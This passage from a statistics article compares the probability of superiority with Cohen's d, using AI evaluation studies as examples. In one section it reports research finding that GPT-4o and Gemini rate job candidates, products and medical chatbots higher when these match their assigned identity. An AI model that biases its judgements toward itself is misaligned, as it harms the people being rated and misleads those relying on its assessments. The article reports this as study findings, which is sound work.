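Resampling fails when one variant wins every pair in the original data, because redrawing from the same scores can never produce a loss for that variant. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, which looks like certainty. DeepSWE-preview's ten runs at each temperature would give this interval, as would three runs or even one run at each temperature.

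An alternative comes from the statisticians Brunner and Munzel, who test directly whether the probability of superiority is 0.5. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* recommends framing the comparison in this way when averages are a poor summary, as with ratings on an agree-or-disagree scale. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each A score, find the share of B's scores that it beats, counting ties as half. In the example, these shares are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.70 and their variance (the squared standard deviation) is 0.12.
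2. For each B score, find the share of A's scores that beat it. These shares are 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Their average is also 0.70 and their variance is 0.05.
3. Divide each variance by its number of scores, add the two results, and take the square root. This gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate: √(0.12/5 + 0.05/5) ≈ 0.18.

*Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* gives formulas for the same variances in terms of ranks, for medical trials in which researchers analyse the results several times as patients enrol.

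The estimate is 0.20 above 0.5, or about 1.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.31. With such a small sample, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. This gives 0.26 to 1.14, but a probability can't exceed 1. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval for the logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), which has no upper or lower limit, and convert its ends back to probabilities. The interval is then 0.22 to 0.95, so five runs of each variant are compatible with anything from B usually winning to A almost always winning.

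The Brunner–Munzel method is an approximation that needs a reasonable number of scores. According to *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (2026), researchers should consider a permutation version when either group has fewer than about ten scores. A permutation test shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the scores in every possible way, or in thousands of random ways, and checks how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The paper's simulations used normally distributed scores. The advice is less clear for coarse ratings, because in the simulations with outcomes of 0, 1 and 2, a permutation test by Neubert and Brunner also performed poorly with ten scores per group.

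### Runs that influence each other

All these intervals assume that the runs are independent, meaning that one run's result doesn't affect another's. AI agents can break this assumption by talking to each other, sharing a memory, or reading files that an earlier run left behind.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave groups of eight copies of the same language model a budget to divide among projects. Each copy also received a private document arguing for certain priorities. Some groups then discussed the budget for 30 rounds, while the others did not talk. Afterwards, all the copies answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The answers of the copies that had talked shifted more, by about 0.9 points summed over five personality traits. The result was almost the same in a second scenario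 with a different budget.

Copies that talk to each other can therefore become more alike, and eight similar scores contain less information than eight independent ones. The standard correction uses the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike the scores within a group are than scores from different groups. With k scores per group, the design factor is

1 + (k − 1) × intraclass correlation

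The highest correlation Zheng and colleagues found was 0.129, which gives a design factor of about 1.9. At that correlation, the eight copies count as only about four independent ones, and an interval that ignores this is too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. The lowest correlation was slightly negative, so the effect was not uniform.

Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the estimate but calculating its uncertainty from whole groups. Each group contributes one score, and a bootstrap resamples groups instead of individual agents, so eight groups of eight agents count as eight runs, not 64.

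For ordinary evaluations, it is easier to prevent the problem. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search software for security flaws. They started every run in a fresh environment so that an agent could not reuse anything from an earlier attempt. They also advise running two variants at the same time, because the company that hosts a model may change it without notice. If all of A's runs were on Monday and all of B's on Friday, a change between those days would look like a difference between the variants.

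### The probability that A is really better

Researchers also report a different number that sounds almost the same as the probability of superiority. In their talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) compared three language models on 25 R programming tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and each attempt was graded incorrect, partially correct or correct. They concluded that Claude 4 Sonnet had a 92.1% probability of being better than GPT 4.1.

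The 92.1% figure comes from a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a range of plausible differences between the models and updates it with the data. It is the probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, that Claude has any advantage at all, not how often Claude's answers beat GPT's.

Kuhn and Couch's results also allow a rough estimate of the probability of superiority. A non-Bayesian version of their model gives an odds ratio of 1.73, so on any given task, the odds of a higher grade are 1.73 times as high for Claude. In this type of model, an odds ratio R corresponds to a probability of superiority of at most

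R(R − 1 − ln R) / (R − 1)²

which is 0.59 for R = 1.73. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the formula ignores ties and three grades produce many of them. On equally hard tasks, a random Claude answer would thus win no more than 59 of 100 pairings with a random GPT answer, with ties split evenly.

The support assistant's three-point lead, with a standard deviation of 15, gives a probability of superiority of 0.56 whether each variant handles 50 conversations or 5,000. For the same lead, the Bayesian probability that the new variant is better rises with more conversations. If all differences seemed equally plausible at the start, it would be about 84% after 50 conversations each and above 99.99% after 5,000.

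In this respect the Bayesian probability resembles a p-value. When the starting assumptions favour neither side and have little influence, it is roughly one minus half the p-value. Kuhn and Couch's non-Bayesian analysis gave a p-value of 0.156, which converts to 1 − 0.078 = 0.922, close to their Bayesian probability of 92.1%.

"A has a 70% chance of beating B" could describe either the probability of superiority or the Bayesian probability that A is better on average. It is clearer to write "a random run of A outscores a random run of B 70% of the time" for the first and "we are 92% sure that A is better on average" for the second.

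### What three runs can show

Conde and colleagues mainly score their agents by F1, which falls both when an agent misses real flaws and when it reports false ones. They ran each setup only three times because the agents are expensive to run. With so few runs, a real difference may not produce a statistically significant p-value, so they recommend reporting Cohen's d as well.

In one comparison of two agents that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, PentAGI's F1 score was 12.35% higher than Strix's (p = 0.0577, d = 2.168). Conde and colleagues call this a large effect and warn that someone relying on the p-value alone would dismiss it as noise. They describe d as a "sample-size-independent" measure of effect size.

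That description applies to the true d, the value we would get from an unlimited number of runs. An estimate from three runs depends on the sample size in two ways.

The first is bias. Small samples tend to exaggerate d, mostly because three scores often lie closer together than the full distribution does, and dividing by a standard deviation that is too small makes d too large. The statistician Larry Hedges introduced a correction, and the corrected value is known as Hedges's g:

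g ≈ d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

With three runs per variant, the correction factor is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, so Conde and colleagues' d of 2.168 becomes a g of about 1.73. If the scores are normal, the probability of superiority falls from 0.94 to 0.89. The correction matters much less for larger samples. *Standardized Differences*, a guide to the statistical software package effectsize, compares the fuel economy of automatic and manual cars in a sample of 32, and the correction changes d only from −1.48 to −1.44.

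The second and larger problem is random scatter, which Hedges's correction doesn't remove. Suppose two variants are equally good and their scores are normally distributed. With three runs of each, d is above 0.8 or below −0.8 in about 38% of comparisons. Hedges's correction lowers this only to 29%. Without the correction, the median size of d, ignoring its sign, is about 0.6, and extreme values pull the mean up to 0.82.

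Three runs of each variant make only nine pairs, so without ties the estimated probability of superiority can take ten values, from 0/9 to 9/9. Under Vargha and Delaney's thresholds, two variants with identical score distributions show a "large" difference 40% of the time. One of them wins all nine pairs 10% of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three separate them completely.

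The table shows how often two equal variants with normal scores would look different by each measure:

| Runs per variant | d above 0.8 or below −0.8 | Probability of superiority at least 0.71 or at most 0.29 | One variant wins every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 24% | 31% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9% | 12% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% | practically never |

For a given number of runs, d also adds no evidence to the p-value, because both depend only on the t statistic. With three runs of each variant, d is the t statistic multiplied by √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, so it must exceed about 2.27 to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. Any d between 0.8 and 2.27 is therefore "large" but not significant. If the scores are normal with equal spread, the 95% confidence interval for the d of 2.168 runs from just below 0 to about 4.3, which corresponds to a probability of superiority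 from just below 50% to more than 99%.

Conde and colleagues' full table compares four setups in pairs on four measures, which gives 24 values of d. Eighteen are "large", but only eight have p-values below 5%. If the setups were all equal, we would expect only about one of the 24 p-values to fall below 5%, so some of the differences are surely real. The other ten "large" effects are harder to interpret.

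Conde and colleagues do not treat these ten consistently. They consider PentAGI's F1 lead when it uses Claude Sonnet instead of GPT-5.4 (d = 2.033, p = 0.0835) practically meaningful. Yet they conclude that Claude Code and PentAGI with Sonnet are the most similar pair, with d values that are "moderate or below". Three of that pair's four values are 0.850, 1.247 and 1.553, all above their 0.8 threshold for "large". The two may well be the most similar pair, but d alone doesn't support that conclusion.

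With three runs per variant, the six scores can be split in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value from an exact permutation test can't fall below 2/20 = 0.10, even if one variant wins every pair. Zheng and colleagues reached this minimum twice when they removed part of their agents' memory system and ran three groups per condition, and they presented those results only as exploratory. Conde and colleagues' smaller p-values depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check. With four runs per variant, there are 70 possible splits and the minimum is 2/70 ≈ 0.03, so four is the smallest number of runs per variant with which this test can reach the conventional 5% level.

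### How often the weaker variant comes out ahead

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often small comparisons pick the wrong winner. They ran three coding agents with two language models on their flight-delay task, repeating each of the six agent–model pairings 52 times, and scored the resulting programs on a million flights the agents had never seen. The highest and lowest average AUC among the six pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between repeated runs of the same pairing.

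They then compared pairings that used the same model, taking every possible set of three runs from each. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, where a coin toss would pick the wrong pairing 50% of the time.

If scores are normal, d is enough to predict these error rates. Averaging k runs shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √k, so the weaker variant leads after k runs of each with probability

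Φ(−d × √(k/2))

The probability of superiority between runs is the chance that running each variant once (k = 1) will rank them correctly. The chance that one run of each will fail to rank them correctly is one minus this probability.

The widest gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053 AUC, between pi and OpenCode, with a d of about 0.48. The formula gives a 37% chance that the weaker agent leads after one run each, 28% after three and 14% after ten. The narrowest gap was 0.0015, with a d of about 0.13, which gives the weaker agent a 44% chance of leading after three runs. The two three-run figures match the ends of the range that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found by direct comparison.

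Replacing one model with a larger one from the same family raised the average AUC by 0.0091, or 0.87 standard deviations. With 52 runs per agent on each model, the difference was clearly real. But when comparing one run of each model, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time. This share ranged from 15% with the pi agent to 35% with the OpenCode agent.

Detecting a difference reliably takes many more runs. For an 80% chance of a significant result, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the approximation

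runs per variant ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting the larger model's advantage takes about 21 runs of each model. Telling apart the agents with the widest observed gaps takes about 39 runs on one model and 113 on another. Because these gaps were chosen after the results were known, real comparisons would probably need more. The paper recommends planning around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

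More runs on the same test data also can't show whether the result will hold on new data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, this lowers the probability of superiority from 0.73 to 0.62 and raises the number of runs needed from 21 to about 82.

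A few runs are enough to show a difference that is large compared with the variation between runs. In an earlier part of the study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran pi and Claude Code three times each on the same hosted model. At list prices, the pi runs cost $0.08, $0.11 and $0.05, and the Claude Code runs cost $1.41, $2.95 and $1.21. Most of the gap arose because the host's prompt cache, which makes repeated input cheaper, rarely worked for Claude Code with that model.

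The probability of superiority is 1, as it would be for any two sets of three scores that don't overlap, and d is about 2.6, not far above PentAGI's 2.168. But costs are skewed, and taking logarithms first raises d to about 7, with a p-value of about 0.001. The difference is easier to see in the raw costs, where the cheapest Claude Code run cost eleven times as much as the most expensive pi run.

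## What are the reasons for reporting it instead of Cohen's d?

There are three main arguments for the probability of superiority. Cohen's d breaks down when many scores are at the limit of a scale, a measure based only on order suits ratings and skewed counts, and readers are said to find a probability easier to understand. The first two arguments are sound, with limits. On the third, experiments show that a probability helps people who would otherwise see only a difference between averages, but they have barely compared it with d. Cohen's d remains more convenient for combining studies.

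### Scores at the limit of a scale

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) report values of d as extreme as −46.6 in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, after each. One list had eight positive words, such as "love" and "peace", and eight negative ones, such as "hate" and "war". Another had 12 pronouns, some meaning "me" and the others "not me". GPT-4o's score is the share of words it paired in GPT's favour, with GPT beside the positive or "me" words and Claude beside the rest. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

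One line in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message, told GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT or that it was Claude. Lehr and colleagues sent 240 separate queries in each condition:

| Words | Identity in the system prompt | Mean score | SD | Cohen's d | Queries leaning towards GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | ChatGPT | 0.912 | 0.258 | 1.6 | 218 of 238 |
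| Positive and negative | Claude | 0.004 | 0.018 | −26.8 | 0 of 240 |
| "Me" and "not me" | ChatGPT | 0.989 | 0.089 | 5.5 | 238 of 240 |
| "Me" and "not me" | Claude | 0.001 | 0.011 | −46.6 | 0 of 240 |

These values of d compare one set of scores with the fixed number 0.5:

d = (M − 0.5) / s

With the positive and negative words, the mean score was 0.41 above neutral under the ChatGPT prompt and 0.50 below neutral under the Claude prompt. The preference under the Claude prompt is about 1.2 times as strong, but its d is 17 times as large, almost entirely because its standard deviation was 0.018, compared with 0.258 under the ChatGPT prompt. When nearly every query gives the same extreme score, the standard deviation is close to zero, so a moderate distance from neutral produces a very large d.

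A few words can then change d enormously. The published figures for the pronouns fit a pattern in which 236 of the 240 queries scored exactly 0 and, in each of the other four, GPT-4o paired one of the 12 pronouns the other way. With eight such queries instead of four, d would have been −33. With one, it would have been −93, and with none, the standard deviation would have been zero and d undefined. In all four cases, every query leaned towards Claude, and at most eight of the 2,880 pairings went the other way.

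The scores here are compared with a fixed reference point, so the right formula is Φ(d), the share of a normal distribution that lies on the favoured side of that point. Φ(d/√2) doesn't apply because it describes a pair of random scores. For the d of 1.6, Φ(d) gives 94% and Φ(d/√2) gives 87%. The actual count is 218 of 238, or 92%. Φ(d) is slightly off because the scores were far from normally distributed, with most at or near 1 and a few near 0.

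Lehr and colleagues also compared the two system prompts, and the pronoun scores under the ChatGPT and Claude prompts differed by a d of 15.6. Φ(d/√2) is at least the right kind of formula for comparing two groups, but here it implies that the Claude prompt would give the higher score in fewer than one in a trillion trillion pairings. The counts in the table give a more believable answer. Of the 240 scores under the ChatGPT prompt, 238 were above 0.5, and all those under the Claude prompt were below it, so the probability of superiority is between 0.992 and 1.

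Excluding a few answers can also change d a lot when scores are near their maximum. In an earlier experiment in the models' ordinary web interfaces, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred its own name to GPT's with a d of 5.2. Lehr and colleagues had left out eight answers as indirect refusals, for example because Claude gave itself every word, good and bad, to avoid attaching bad words to a competitor. Including those answers lowered the mean score only from 0.970 to 0.927, but it lowered d from 5.2 to 2.7. If the eight answers count as ties, and each tie counts as half, the share of answers that favoured Claude falls from 99% to 95%.

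A milder ceiling affects both measures about equally. Suppose two versions of the support assistant would average 100 and 105 points on a scale with no upper limit, with a standard deviation of 10. Cohen's d would be 0.50 and the probability of superiority 0.64. If the grader's scale stops at 100, half of the old version's conversations and 69% of the new one's receive exactly 100. Cohen's d falls to 0.40 and the probability to 0.61. Switching to the probability doesn't recover the lost information, so the remedy is a harder test.

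### A study where the measures agree

The word lists are an artificial task, so Lehr and colleagues tested whether models also favour themselves in realistic decisions. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another, a proposal for security software built on one of the models, and the safety of a medical chatbot built on one of them. Each query contained four questions answered on a seven-point scale, and the score was the average of the four answers. Again, the system prompt gave the model either its real name or a competitor's. The researchers ran 240 queries for each of 48 combinations, or 11,520 in total.

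For this experiment, the paper's supplement reports both d and the probability of superiority. The option that matched the model's assigned identity won 65.6% of pairings, averaged over all comparisons, with 70.6% for GPT-4o and 60.6% for Gemini.

The table shows five of the 24 comparisons. The gap is the average rating of the option that matched the assigned identity minus the average rating of the other option.

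| Model and assigned identity | What it rated | Gap in points | Cohen's d | Probability converted from d | Probability from counting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as ChatGPT | Job candidate praising GPT or Gemini | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as ChatGPT | Security software using GPT or Gemini | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o as Gemini | Medical chatbot using Gemini or GPT | 0.55 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
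| Gemini as Claude | Medical chatbot using Claude or Gemini | 0.38 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gemini as Gemini | Medical chatbot using Gemini or Claude | −0.14 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In all 24 comparisons, the probability converted from d is within three percentage points of the one found by counting pairs. The average d is 0.61, which converts to 67%, close to the 65.6% that Lehr and colleagues report. The scores were not normally distributed, but the conversion still worked because they were far enough from the ends of the scale and the groups were equal in size. Here the choice between the two measures depends only on which is easier to read.

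Like d, the probability can also make a small difference in ratings look large. The security software that matched GPT-4o's identity scored only 0.12 points higher on a seven-point scale, yet won 69% of pairings. Lehr and colleagues explain that models use only a narrow part of such scales, so small gaps are large relative to the spread. A reader who sees only "69%" would probably imagine a bigger difference in the ratings.

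Lehr and colleagues describe the probability of superiority as how often a decision based on the model's rating would favour the matching option. That is true if someone asks for one rating of each option, picks the higher and tosses a coin when they tie. Ties are probably common, because an average of four whole-number ratings moves in steps of 0.25, about the standard deviation of the job candidates' scores. If the scores were otherwise roughly normal, about a quarter of candidate pairings would tie, and the candidate who praised GPT would be rated strictly higher about 59% of the time instead of 72%.

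The 72% also applies only when each candidate is rated once. If a company asked for 20 ratings of each candidate and compared the averages, the candidate who praised GPT would score higher about 99% of the time. A small, consistent bias therefore matters more when a system averages many ratings, and neither d nor the probability makes this obvious.

Lehr and colleagues report both measures but use d as their main one because they consider it standard and widely understood by scientists. They add that their large samples generally deal with non-normal scores, and their equal group sizes with unequal variances. Equal group sizes do make the conversion from d to the probability of superiority hold when the standard deviations differ. The point about large samples is weaker, because a large sample makes a t-test more trustworthy when scores aren't normal but doesn't make the scores normal, and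 the d of −46.6 came from 240 queries.

### Using only the order of the scores

The probability of superiority stays the same when all the scores are changed in a way that preserves their order, such as by taking logarithms, because it depends only on which score in each pair is higher. Cohen's d usually changes because it depends on the distances between scores.

This matters for ratings by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge might call each answer poor, fair, good or excellent. The order of these labels is clear, but nothing says that the step from good to excellent is as big as the step from fair to good. Suppose a judge rates two variants as follows:

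| Rating | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 10% |
| Fair | 10% | 55% |
| Good | 80% | 0% |
| Excellent | 0% | 35% |

If the ratings count as 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, A averages 2.70 and B 2.60, and d is 0.11 in A's favour. If "excellent" counts as 5 points instead of 4, B's average rises to 2.95 and d becomes −0.21, in B's favour. The probability that A beats B is 0.56 on both scales.

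Researchers who assign points to ratings arbitrarily can get a positive or a negative d from the same ratings. But if a team has good reason to think that an excellent answer is worth much more than a good one, d on a suitable scale can take account of that, unlike the probability of superiority.

A single extreme value also distorts the probability less than it distorts Cohen's d. In the earlier example of five runs each, the probability that A beats B was 0.70 and d was 0.75. Suppose a logging error turns B's best score from 70 into 700. That score now beats all five of A's scores instead of three, so the probability falls to 0.62. Cohen's d falls to −0.61, which wrongly suggests a clear advantage for B.

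Żatuchin chose Cliff's delta over d for similar reasons when auditing the brands that chatbots recommend. One can still calculate d for skewed counts with many zeros, but interpreting it in the usual way, as a gap in standard deviations, is misleading. Żatuchin therefore reports d mainly in a version that reduces the influence of extreme counts, so that readers can compare it with earlier work.

The audit's data only partly support this argument. Gemini's answers to one set of gift questions named 11.8 brands on average, with a variance of 11.9. Counts like these are only slightly skewed, so converting d to a probability would give nearly the right value. The argument is stronger for the other two models, which named almost no brands. The current version of the paper corrects an earlier one that included some results from synthetic data. Żatuchin's research group produced all the datasets,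 and a company Żatuchin is affiliated with uses the method in a commercial product.

The probability of superiority uses only the order of the ratings, but it can still change if a new scale merges different ratings. If the team in the example counts "good" and "excellent" as a pass, A passes 80% of the time and B 35%, and the probability for A rises from 0.56 to 0.73. If only "excellent" is a pass, A never passes and the probability falls to 0.33.

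Averaging ratings also reintroduces the distances between rating levels. When a judge rates 500 answers per run and a team compares the runs' average ratings, each average depends on how many points an "excellent" is worth, so a probability of superiority calculated from those averages can change when the points change. To use only the order of the ratings, the team has to compare individual ratings.

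### Do readers understand it better?

Several experiments have tested how people respond to different ways of presenting the same result. Some asked participants which statement they found clear or informative, and others checked whether participants drew the right conclusion.

Brooks, Dalal and Nolan (2014), in *Are Common Language Effect Sizes Easier to Understand Than Traditional Effect Sizes?*, tested the claim that non-statisticians struggle with traditional measures. The traditional measures were the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, and its square, the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. According to Zhang (2018), in *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics*, people found the alternatives, including the probability of superiority, easier to understand, and thought more highly of a training programme when they read about its effect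 described that way.

Zhang then ran a similar experiment on the ACT, the college admission test. Of 225 Americans recruited online, 172 passed an attention check. Each saw one of five descriptions of how well ACT scores predict college grades: r, r², or one of three alternatives, including the probability that a student with an above-median ACT score gets better grades than one with a below-median score. Participants rated how well they understood the information and how useful they thought the test was for admissions.

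The three alternatives together scored higher than r and r² on the questions about understanding and usefulness. Zhang reports d values of 0.89 for understanding and 0.61 for usefulness, which convert to probabilities of superiority of about 0.73 and 0.67. There was no noticeable difference among the three alternatives.

Both experiments compared the probability with r and r², not with d. They also relied on people's own judgement of whether they understood, and someone can feel sure of a wrong interpretation. The higher usefulness ratings are ambiguous because all five descriptions came from the same data. The alternatives made the same test look better, which might correct an impression that r² makes too weak or create one that is too strong.

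Hanel and Mehler (2019), in *Beyond Reporting Statistical Significance*, did include d. In three studies with 652 participants in total, they described one invented difference between two groups in seven ways and asked people to rate how informative each was, from 1 to 7. The difference had a d of 0.43. Besides the probability of superiority, 62%, the descriptions included Cohen's U₃, the share of one group that scores above the other group's average, which was 67%. The plainest description mentioned only that the difference was statistically significant. The average ratings of five of the seven were:

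| Description | Study 1 (297 people) | Study 2 (149 people) | Study 3 (206 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's U₃ | 4.50 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Probability of superiority | 4.39 | 4.82 | 5.13 |
| Overlap of the two groups | 4.18 | 4.40 | 3.77 |
| "Statistically significant" only | 4.71 | 3.50 | 5.06 |
| Cohen's d | 3.03 | 3.51 | 3.13 |

Cohen's d ranked near the bottom every time, and people clearly preferred the probability of superiority. The wording probably contributed, because the description of d mentioned means and standard deviations and had more jargon than most of the others. Level of education made no clear difference. In the first study, people with more statistical experience rated d higher, but the order of the seven descriptions stayed the same.

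U₃ did slightly better than the probability of superiority. Of the people who preferred one of the two, 243 chose U₃ and 159 chose the probability of superiority. U₃ is always larger for the same positive d, and readers are likely to confuse the two. For example, U₃ is the share of men who are taller than the average woman, while the probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman.

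Ratings of this kind measure what people like to read, which isn't the same as what they learn from it. In the first study, the sentence that mentioned only statistical significance had the highest average rating, even though it contains no information about the size of the difference. Hanel and Mehler suggest that people may have liked it because it was familiar. In the second study, every other description began with the same sentence and added an effect size, and the sentence on its own got the lowest rating.

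The second study also found that people who were told only that a difference exists overestimated its size, on average. Participants read that a large study had found women to be more anxious than men, then estimated what percentage of women are more anxious than the average man. The average guess was 68%, and the correct figure was 61%. For a similar question about caring for others, the average guess was 72%, and the correct figure was again 61%.

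### What people do with the number

*Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) measured decisions instead of opinions. In four experiments with 750, 1,800, 1,200 and 1,200 participants, people imagined facing an equally skilled opponent in a contest to slide a boulder further, with 250 "Ice Dollars" for the winner. They could rent a better boulder, which slid 104 metres on average instead of 100, with a standard deviation of about 15 metres for both. Cohen's d was about 0.25, and the better boulder would win 57% of the time.

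The better boulder raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so the correct price for someone who cares only about the average payout is 250 × 0.07 = 17.5 Ice Dollars. Participants stated how much they would pay and how many of 100 contests they expected to win.

In the first experiment, people saw only information about the averages, and their offers missed the correct price by an average of 41 to more than 66 Ice Dollars, depending on the format. They also overestimated their chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points in every format. The worst format was a graph of the two averages with 95% confidence intervals, which led people to expect about 90 wins in 100. Kim and colleagues suspect that people mistook the narrow intervals, which showed how precisely the averages were known, for the range of individual slides.

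In the second experiment, everyone first saw that graph and answered the questions. They then received one extra piece of information, or none, and could change their answers. These were the main results for the amount people would pay:

- Reading that they could expect to win 57 of 100 contests reduced people's errors by 53% on average.
- A comparison with 16- and 15-year-old girls' heights, which Cohen had used for a small effect, worked about as well. So did giving the range that would contain 95% of the slides with each boulder.
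- Reading that the difference was "small" relative to the variation between slides helped significantly less than the probability. So did a comparison with winter temperatures in New York.

In the third experiment, adding any of the other descriptions to the probability gave no significant further improvement. In the fourth, the probability also reduced errors by 26% to 41% among people who had first read other descriptions of the averages. But people still offered much more than 17.5 Ice Dollars on average after revising their answers.

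This is the strongest evidence that the probability helps people decide, but it isn't quite evidence that the probability beats d, because the descriptions gave only Cohen's label for d, not its value. The contest also suits the probability, since a win pays the same whether the boulder slides one metre further or 50. If the prize had been one Ice Dollar per metre, the better boulder would have been worth 4 Ice Dollars more, which is the difference between the averages and can't be worked out from the 57%. A team that pays for each minute an AI agent runs also needs the difference between the averages, while a team that sends each request to two models and keeps the better answer is closer to the original contest.

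Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, tested the same confusion among experts. In three preregistered experiments, participants saw the same findings in different kinds of graph. Scientists usually emphasise how precisely they have estimated an average more than how much individual outcomes vary. Zhang and colleagues found that this emphasis can mislead readers considerably, and that even experts confuse the two. Their results are a reason to report the variation between individual outcomes, whether as a probability, a standard deviation or a plot of all the scores.

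The same confusion could easily arise in AI evaluation. With 5,000 conversations per variant and a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval for each support assistant's average extends only about 0.4 points either way. A chart of the averages would show 70 and 73 clearly separated, although the old assistant wins 44 of every 100 random pairings. Kim and colleagues recommend stating the probability as a number of wins out of 100, because earlier research found that people understand this better than a percentage.

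All these experiments used descriptions of psychological, educational or invented results, and most participants were members of the public. Developers who compare AI variants every week might be more comfortable with d.

### The case for d

Even people who find the probability easier to understand often recommend d for other purposes. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the probability of superiority more intuitive than d. But Lakens thinks the best way to interpret d is to compare it with other effects in the literature, which requires many studies to report the same measure. Older studies usually give averages and standard deviations, which are enough to calculate d. Calculating the probability without assuming normal distributions requires the individual scores or the Mann–Whitney U.

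This makes d convenient for meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. A common method weights each study's d by one divided by its variance, so that more precise estimates count for more. The variance of d is approximately

(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))

Suppose one evaluation with 50 conversations per variant finds a d of 0.4, and another with 200 per variant finds 0.1. Their variances are about 0.041 and 0.010, so the larger study gets about four times the weight. The combined d is 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.33. This converts to a probability of superiority of 0.54, with an interval from about 0.49 to 0.59. The conversion assumes normal scores, and combining the studies requires that both calculate d from the same kind of score, because d values for items and for whole runs are not comparable.

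Planning the size of a study is often given as another reason to use d, as in the formula of 16/d² runs per variant. But there is an equally simple formula for the probability. If two variants are equally good and there are few ties, the standard error of the estimated probability with n scores each is about √(1/(6n)). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true probability P has to be about 2.8 standard errors from 0.5, which gives

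scores per variant ≈ 1.3 / (P − 0.5)²

For a "small" probability of superiority of 0.556, the formula gives about 415 scores per variant, compared with about 392 for a t-test of the equivalent d of 0.2. Ignoring the distances between scores requires only about 5% more data even when the scores are perfectly normal, the case that suits d best. The formula also fits Żatuchin's simulations of skewed counts. For a Cliff's delta of 0.474, it gives about 23 runs, and the simulations needed 15 to 25.

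Cohen's d does have the advantage that it keeps growing as the gap between two variants widens, whereas the probability of superiority can hardly rise once one variant wins nearly every pairing. If two new variants lead an old one by 4 and 8 standard deviations, their probabilities of superiority are 0.998 and practically 1. Multiplying d by the standard deviation also gives back the gap in points, seconds or dollars. But d's sensitivity to the gap is useful only if the standard deviation is a sensible unit, and it wasn't when four stray pronouns determined whether d was −33, −47 or −93.

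The raw difference is often easier to interpret than either Cohen's d or the probability of superiority. A task force of the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, advising the government's education statistics agency, strongly supported reporting effect sizes but noted that most people can make sense of a difference of $250 and not of an effect size of 0.85. The equivalent probability, 0.73, is easier to explain, but readers couldn't tell from it that the difference was $250.

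## How has machine learning research used it to judge improvements?

Current practice goes back to two papers from 2021. One proposed that researchers accept a new training method only if it beats the old one often enough across repeated training runs, with a threshold of 75%. The other averaged the probability over all the tasks in a benchmark. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, still report this average as the "probability of improvement". Both proposals are better than comparing two single scores, but the 75% rule is more lenient than it sounds, and the average can hide tasks on which the new method does worse. A paper from November 2026 mistakenly compares the probability with zero instead of 0.5.

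### What should vary between runs

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much a model's score varies by chance alone on five tasks, including classifying images, judging the sentiment of film reviews and predicting which peptides bind to an immune protein. For each source of chance in the training procedure, they retrained the model 200 times, varying only that source.

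The choice of training and test data caused the most variance. The random starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally caused less than half as much. Searching for good hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training, added about as much variance as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as the gains between successive published records.

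Ideally, every run would use a new random split of the data, new seeds and a new hyperparameter search. For one set of 100 runs, this took 1,070 hours of computing. Searching once and reusing the result took 21 hours, but the runs are then correlated because they all depend on the same search, so each extra run adds less information than an independent one would.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs differing only in their starting weights were at best as informative as two fully independent runs. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, 100 runs were as informative as between two and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. A result such as "A beats B in 75% of runs" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what varied between runs.

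### The 75% rule

Bouthillier and colleagues train both methods on the same k random splits and count how often A wins:

P(A > B) = (number of splits on which A scores higher) / k

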